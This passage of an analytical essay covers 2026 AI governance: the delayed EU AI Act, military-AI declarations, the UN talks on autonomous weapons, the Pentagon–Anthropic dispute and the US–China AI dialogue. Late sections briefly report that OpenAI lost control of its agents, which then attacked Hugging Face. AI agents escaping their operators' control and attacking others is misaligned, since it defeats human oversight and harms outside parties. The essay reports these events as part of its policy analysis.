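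The AI amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The National Law Review set out the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in fields such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models remained in place. European lawmakers also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on apps that make fake nude images of people and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

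Competitiveness was probably the main reason for the delay, but the technical standards were also late, and several countries had not appointed anyone to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The delay also addressed only part of Draghi's diagnosis, since he blamed expensive energy, scarce investment and fragmented markets as well as regulation.

The EU kept the duties on frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies, and postponed duties that affect thousands of European hospitals, banks and manufacturers. This choice is hard to explain as fear of losing a race to build frontier AI, because a government with that fear would have relaxed the duties on frontier models first. Lawmakers seem to have been protecting ordinary European businesses. They also had little reason to fear that the law would give Chinese companies an advantage, since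 it binds foreign sellers too.

### Promises about military AI

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries later joined it, but China and Russia did not. Members promise to obey international law, train the people who use military AI, test the systems and be able to switch them off if they act in unintended ways. Much of this was already Pentagon policy, so the declaration changed little for the United States. It has no inspectors or penalties.

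Washington launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's own voluntary "call to action". Support for the summit texts has since fallen, according to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. More than 50 countries endorsed the text from The Hague and more than 60 the one from Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, signed on the day. A later list on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. The A Coruña text was the first of the three that neither the United States nor China supported.

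Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to bind themselves when adversaries might not. Dawn quoted him as saying that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to agree on its responsible use. The Netherlands signed the 20 voluntary principles. His comparison does not quite explain why other governments did not sign. Nobody would check compliance, so a government in a true prisoner's dilemma would sign the principles and then ignore them.

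In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several delegates gave another explanation, saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. These countries were unsure how an ally would act in the future, and their hesitation had little to do with China's progress.

### Autonomous weapons

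Governments have been discussing a stricter limit at the UN since 2013. It would cover autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human control. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the head of the Red Cross asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus.

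Talks on lethal autonomous weapons made progress for a while. Dutch diplomats drafted a text, and in September 2025, 42 countries said it was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 6 September that nearly 130 countries had agreed on how to define the weapons.

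On 29 October the General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging governments to negotiate rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus as the five opponents. China, one of nine countries that abstained, says it would accept a binding treaty "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations considers this position a calculated ambiguity. The United States proposed instead to spend five years on a text with no legal force. In 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, it had voted for milder resolutions on the same subject.

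Russia blocked the formal opening of the conference in Geneva that November by objecting to the EU's right to speak, because it did not want the EU to denounce the war in Ukraine. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. After a night of argument over a few words, everyone accepted two more years of talks, in which governments will "elaborate" an instrument rather than "negotiate" one. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia had also insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Governments have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

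The objecting states had reasons to want these weapons apart from the idea of an AI race. Drones already cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine and, according to The New York Times, have made tanks largely obsolete at the front. Russia would be giving up weapons it expects to use in its current war. Verification is also very difficult, because a drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without, and an army could convert one to the other with new software. A state would therefore have good reason to doubt that others were complying. The consensus rule gives any single objector a veto, so the Geneva talks can produce a weak text even when nearly every country wants a strong one.

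Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss chair, expects the new talks to clarify which weapons governments can ban and which they can only regulate. If the talks fail, the governments that want a treaty could write one elsewhere by majority vote. Campaigners did this with cluster bombs in the "Oslo Process", which led to a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and Lithuania withdrew in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way could be strict, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join, and their neighbours would be under pressure to leave.

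### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The company that supplies military AI can also limit its use. In January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that treated military AI as a lasting race in which "speed wins". It required officials to write contracts that let the armed forces use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate with no human involvement. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop both exclusions by 27 February.

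Anthropic refused. Amodei said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he also stressed the importance of democracies using AI to defeat authoritarian adversaries. Both sides therefore wanted to win the AI race, but they disagreed about what the military should be allowed to do to win it. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order.

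The Pentagon mainly argued that the law already set the limits and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. This is a serious point, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. The government could have addressed it by ending the contract. The additional penalty threatened the company's business with other military contractors and served as a warning to other suppliers not to make similar demands.

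Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar protections. If so, Hegseth objected less to the limits than to who would enforce them. OpenAI's deal also shows why a single supplier has little power. A company that refuses a use can lose the contract to an American competitor the same day, long before competition with China becomes a factor. Anthropic nevertheless kept its limits and accepted the loss, which few of the companies' voluntary pledges have required.

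### Who signed what

| Text | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | None | Signed | Signed |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American military declaration, 2023 | None | Wrote it | Stayed out |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | None | Endorsed | Stayed out |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on countries that ratify it | Signed | Stayed out |
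| Paris statement, 2025 | None | Refused | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | None | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | None, but urges negotiations | Voted against | Abstained |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Undecided | Accepted | Accepted |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only clearly binding treaty in the table, and it lets governments exempt national security. None of the texts sets a binding limit on the military or frontier systems over which the two countries compete.

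American behaviour changed more with the president than with the rivalry with China. Biden's government competed hard with China and supported all five texts from 2023 and 2024. Trump's government refused to sign the Paris statement, did not join the A Coruña declaration and voted against the UN resolution. The alarm about DeepSeek in January 2025 may have hardened attitudes before Paris, but it can't explain why the United States then accepted an equally harmless text in Delhi. China has signed all three civilian summit texts in the table but has avoided new military commitments since 2023, apart from agreeing to keep talking in Geneva. The race for military advantage could explain that caution, but so could a general dislike of commitments that might bind its armed forces.

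### National stories and narrow agreements

In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, a study in the MIT Science Policy Review, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compare the United States, China and the EU. They argue that each has a story, rooted in its history, about who its people are and what part the government should play in technology. These stories, which they consider a deeper cause than race appeals, lead to conflicting AI policies that create tension between each pair of powers and obstruct wider agreements.

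The idea helps to explain why the EU began with rights and the United States with markets, but it is less helpful in explaining the timing of policy changes. American history and identity did not change between the Bletchley summit and the Paris summit 15 months later, yet the United States signed the declaration at the first and not at the second. Europe wrote its AI Act and postponed part of it within two years. Elections, lobbying and economic worries are more likely to cause such quick changes, by determining which of a country's several stories its leaders tell.

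Yang and colleagues would like policymakers to understand one another's narratives, but think cooperation is more practical in narrow technical fields where countries have the same needs. Turobov, Coyle and Harding, researchers at Cambridge, had reached a similar conclusion in *Moving beyond competition*. They analysed 714 policy documents on AI, published between 2016 and March 2024 by the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used ChatGPT to help sort the themes and then reviewed the results by hand. They found that the four organisations' approaches mostly complemented each other, and proposed cooperation in farming, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity, where successes would build trust for harder subjects.

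The documents are weak evidence for what rival governments would accept. Officials at these organisations write in the language of consensus, more than half of the documents came from the OECD, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO. The collection also ends before the refusals in Paris and A Coruña. Governments could cooperate for years on easier subjects without agreeing to any limit on frontier AI. A shared system for spotting crop disease, for example, would be useful without restricting anybody.

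Cybersecurity is the exception on the list, because cooperation there would involve abilities that governments compete over. Countries share the danger of AI-assisted attacks. Burnham told Parliament that Britain had seen more of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and one had apparently forced its work and pensions ministry to take services offline. But a model that finds flaws for engineers to repair can also find flaws for spies to exploit. Turobov and colleagues want governments to cooperate on the weaknesses they share. Governments could do that for attacks by criminals, but they will be slower to share a flaw that their own intelligence agencies are using.

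## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an agreement on frontier AI would have little effect without both of them. Their leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026, while American officials kept insisting that their country had to win the AI race. Whether those officials were right depends partly on what China is trying to do.

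### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's main AI policy, the AI+ initiative of August 2025, aims to spread the use of AI throughout the economy. The State Council set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th five-year plan, published in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", so this promise may be more modest than it sounds in English. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which enriched countries that had not invented them.

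The Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which it would probably have to do to build superintelligence itself. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American method of training ever larger language models. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

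Chinese companies spend much less on AI than American ones. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the developer Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba, a much larger company, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is still only about $18 billion a year, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres.

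There is also a case that China is racing, or soon will be. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and their models are close behind the American ones. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. JPMorgan judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two free, downloadable Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, were close to the best American models.

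Published plans are weak evidence against this case, since a government with a secret superintelligence project would not announce it in a five-year plan. China may also be holding back because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits a country with strong factories and plenty of data. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. If China makes better chips of its own, that reason will disappear. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to AGI.

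The evidence so far suggests that China is trying to use AI everywhere and stay close to the frontier, rather than racing to superintelligence. A small gap between Chinese and American models is consistent with either aim, since distillation helps Chinese developers follow American ones cheaply. China is certainly competing in military AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. American officials are therefore right that China is a rival, but they have not shown that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

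### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi did agree on one point when they met in Lima that November. Both governments reported afterwards that the two presidents had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries had accepted the same limit on military AI at the presidential level, but the United States had already adopted such a policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China intended to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither side could verify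 the other's promise, because it concerns software and procedures inside each country's most secret systems. The agreement's main value may come later, if faster weapons tempt either country to automate the decision.

Biden's government tightened its chip controls again two weeks after the Lima meeting. Biden believed firmly in the race with China, and Transformer cites a report that his officials designed every move on AI to keep China from winning it. He could still accept the nuclear promise because it did not reduce America's lead.

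### Beijing, May 2026

Talking to China about AI was politically awkward in Washington in the spring of 2026. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, but within weeks he was arranging talks with Beijing.

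Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected a "protocol" with a narrower purpose, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might exploit it, which gave both governments a new reason to worry about criminals and terrorists as well as each other.

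Diplomats and science officials had handled the Geneva meeting. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators now coordinated the discussions of AI, mainly because they already met often. This would probably link AI safety more closely to disputes about export controls, according to the analysis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought the governments would do better to discuss chips in separate meetings.

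China also had reasons to talk that were unrelated to AI safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing, which faced economic trouble at home, wanted to prolong a truce in the trade war and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Agreeing to discuss AI was a way to keep Trump interested in good relations while giving up little.

### Washington, September 2026

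The first round of the new dialogue took place in New York, days before Xi's state visit. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry said the AI talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

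Shortly before meeting Xi, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global controls on AI. On the morning of the meeting, he posted that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Hours later, with Trump beside him, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) suggests that such language lets Beijing look like the responsible party. Xi's statement also commits China to nothing specific, since he did not name any system that China would refrain from building.

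The governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. China listed eight results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and AI came seventh, just ahead of two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The White House issued a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On the substance they match almost word for word:

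| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" | The same |

The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. China's list did not include this. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the Americans' wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason to be cautious when only one government reports an agreement.

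Neither government accepted any limit on its models. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was so far ahead. He also objected to sharing technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice the usual estimates of six to seven months.

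### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is the reasoning of the security dilemma.

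Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report any agreement on military AI.

The next day Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but he didn't give details either.

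Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, since leaders often say things that officials leave out of a public summary. But China has not confirmed his version in writing, so nobody can hold Beijing to it. His wording also contains two different limits, one on "any military decisions" and one on "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck would break the first but might be allowed under the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

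If the weaker wording is accurate, the agreement probably requires little change. Both militaries could continue to develop autonomous weapons and leave the decision to start a large operation to a general. Seven weeks before the summit, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Three weeks before the summit, the United States voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained.

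Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. He told his interviewer that keeping humans in charge of major operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States still had to stay ahead. He also claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models. That was false, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had prevented his team from using them to defend the company. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

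### How Beijing hears American race talk

American talk of an AI race may have made it harder for people in China to argue for limits. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's first sentence, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safeguards. This fits the theory that talk of a race helps create one. But it is a single remark, passed on to the publication Transformer by one American listener, and nobody has shown that China dropped or weakened a rule because of such talk.

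In Beijing, American proposals to slow down also sounded like part of the race. After Amodei's first essay in September 2026, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI. Commentators in the Global Times were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who struggles to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and he predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought that Americans expected other countries to treat the United States as it would treat them.

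A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these comments are better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send than of what its leaders privately believed. The suspicion was still reasonable, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. Ma's prediction was too cynical, though, because two months later Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for China. Trump similarly suspected that Chinese calls for safety were an attempt to hold America back. When both governments think like this, a country that proposes restraint can lose some of the other's trust.

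China has meanwhile looked for partners elsewhere. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents it to poorer countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many of these countries would therefore probably see a safety agreement that kept chip controls as a way to protect America's lead.

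### Chips and distillation

The talks did not stop either government from trying to slow the other's companies. Before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

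Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls. Trump had already loosened them somewhat by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence, but he gained less from this than he might have hoped because Chinese companies ordered few of the chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

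On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been training models in Southeast Asian data centres on rented chips that they could not legally import. The decision was not simply a move in the negotiations, because it came during a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying. Beijing called the allegations a smear. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing called the curbs "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Xi still went ahead with the meeting.

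Chips are hard for Washington to bargain with. They are probably what China wants most in the AI talks, so they could secure a deeper agreement than promises to share test methods. But America's lead depends heavily on them, and a president who believes the lead is essential will hesitate to trade it for a Chinese promise he cannot check. China, in turn, has little reason to accept a limit on its models while the chip controls remain.

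### What rivalry explains

One could argue that rivalry led the two governments to negotiate, because each has AI that could hurt the other. An incident channel is useful only between countries that might mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Bessent, who had been among the loudest believers in the race, announced the dialogue in May by saying, "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking."

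The timing of the talks fits other explanations better than rivalry. The rivalry was just as intense in 2025, when the two governments held no formal dialogue on AI. By spring 2026, they had a trade truce to protect and their trade officials met regularly, and AI models could help criminals break into computer systems. Both governments feared those criminals, so both could gain from talking even if neither trusted the other.

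There is stronger evidence that rivalry limited what the talks achieved. Immediately after the summit, where he could have offered more, Trump cited America's lead as his reason for not slowing down or sharing technology. He also had an economic reason. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That concern might have led him to refuse safety rules even without a rival. The 2024 talks also produced little, although Biden was much more willing to regulate AI, so part of the problem may be that any serious limit on AI is hard to verify.

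The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create at the same May summit, gives some idea of how quickly their governments can act when they want to. Its members first met by video on 13 November, and its farm group met in Beijing ten days later, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

| Commitment | Done by early December 2026 | What the other side could check |
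|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch (2024) | No known change in practice | Almost nothing |
| AI dialogue | First round held in September; no separate November round announced | Whether officials meet and what they share |
| Incident channel | Agreed, but no sign that it is working | Whether someone answers, but not whether every incident is reported |
| Humans in military decisions | No text published | Almost nothing |
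| Board of Trade | Board and farm group have met | Tariffs and shipments |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI talks. The board deals with goods that both governments consider harmless, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the governments may have chosen an easy subject to build trust. But an incident channel should also be fairly easy to set up, since it needs only a few officials, a secure line and a definition of an incident. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing in July, when OpenAI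 lost control of its agents.

The Shenzhen summit itself may have counted as the November exchange, because Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. In September the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the announced results do not mention it either. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
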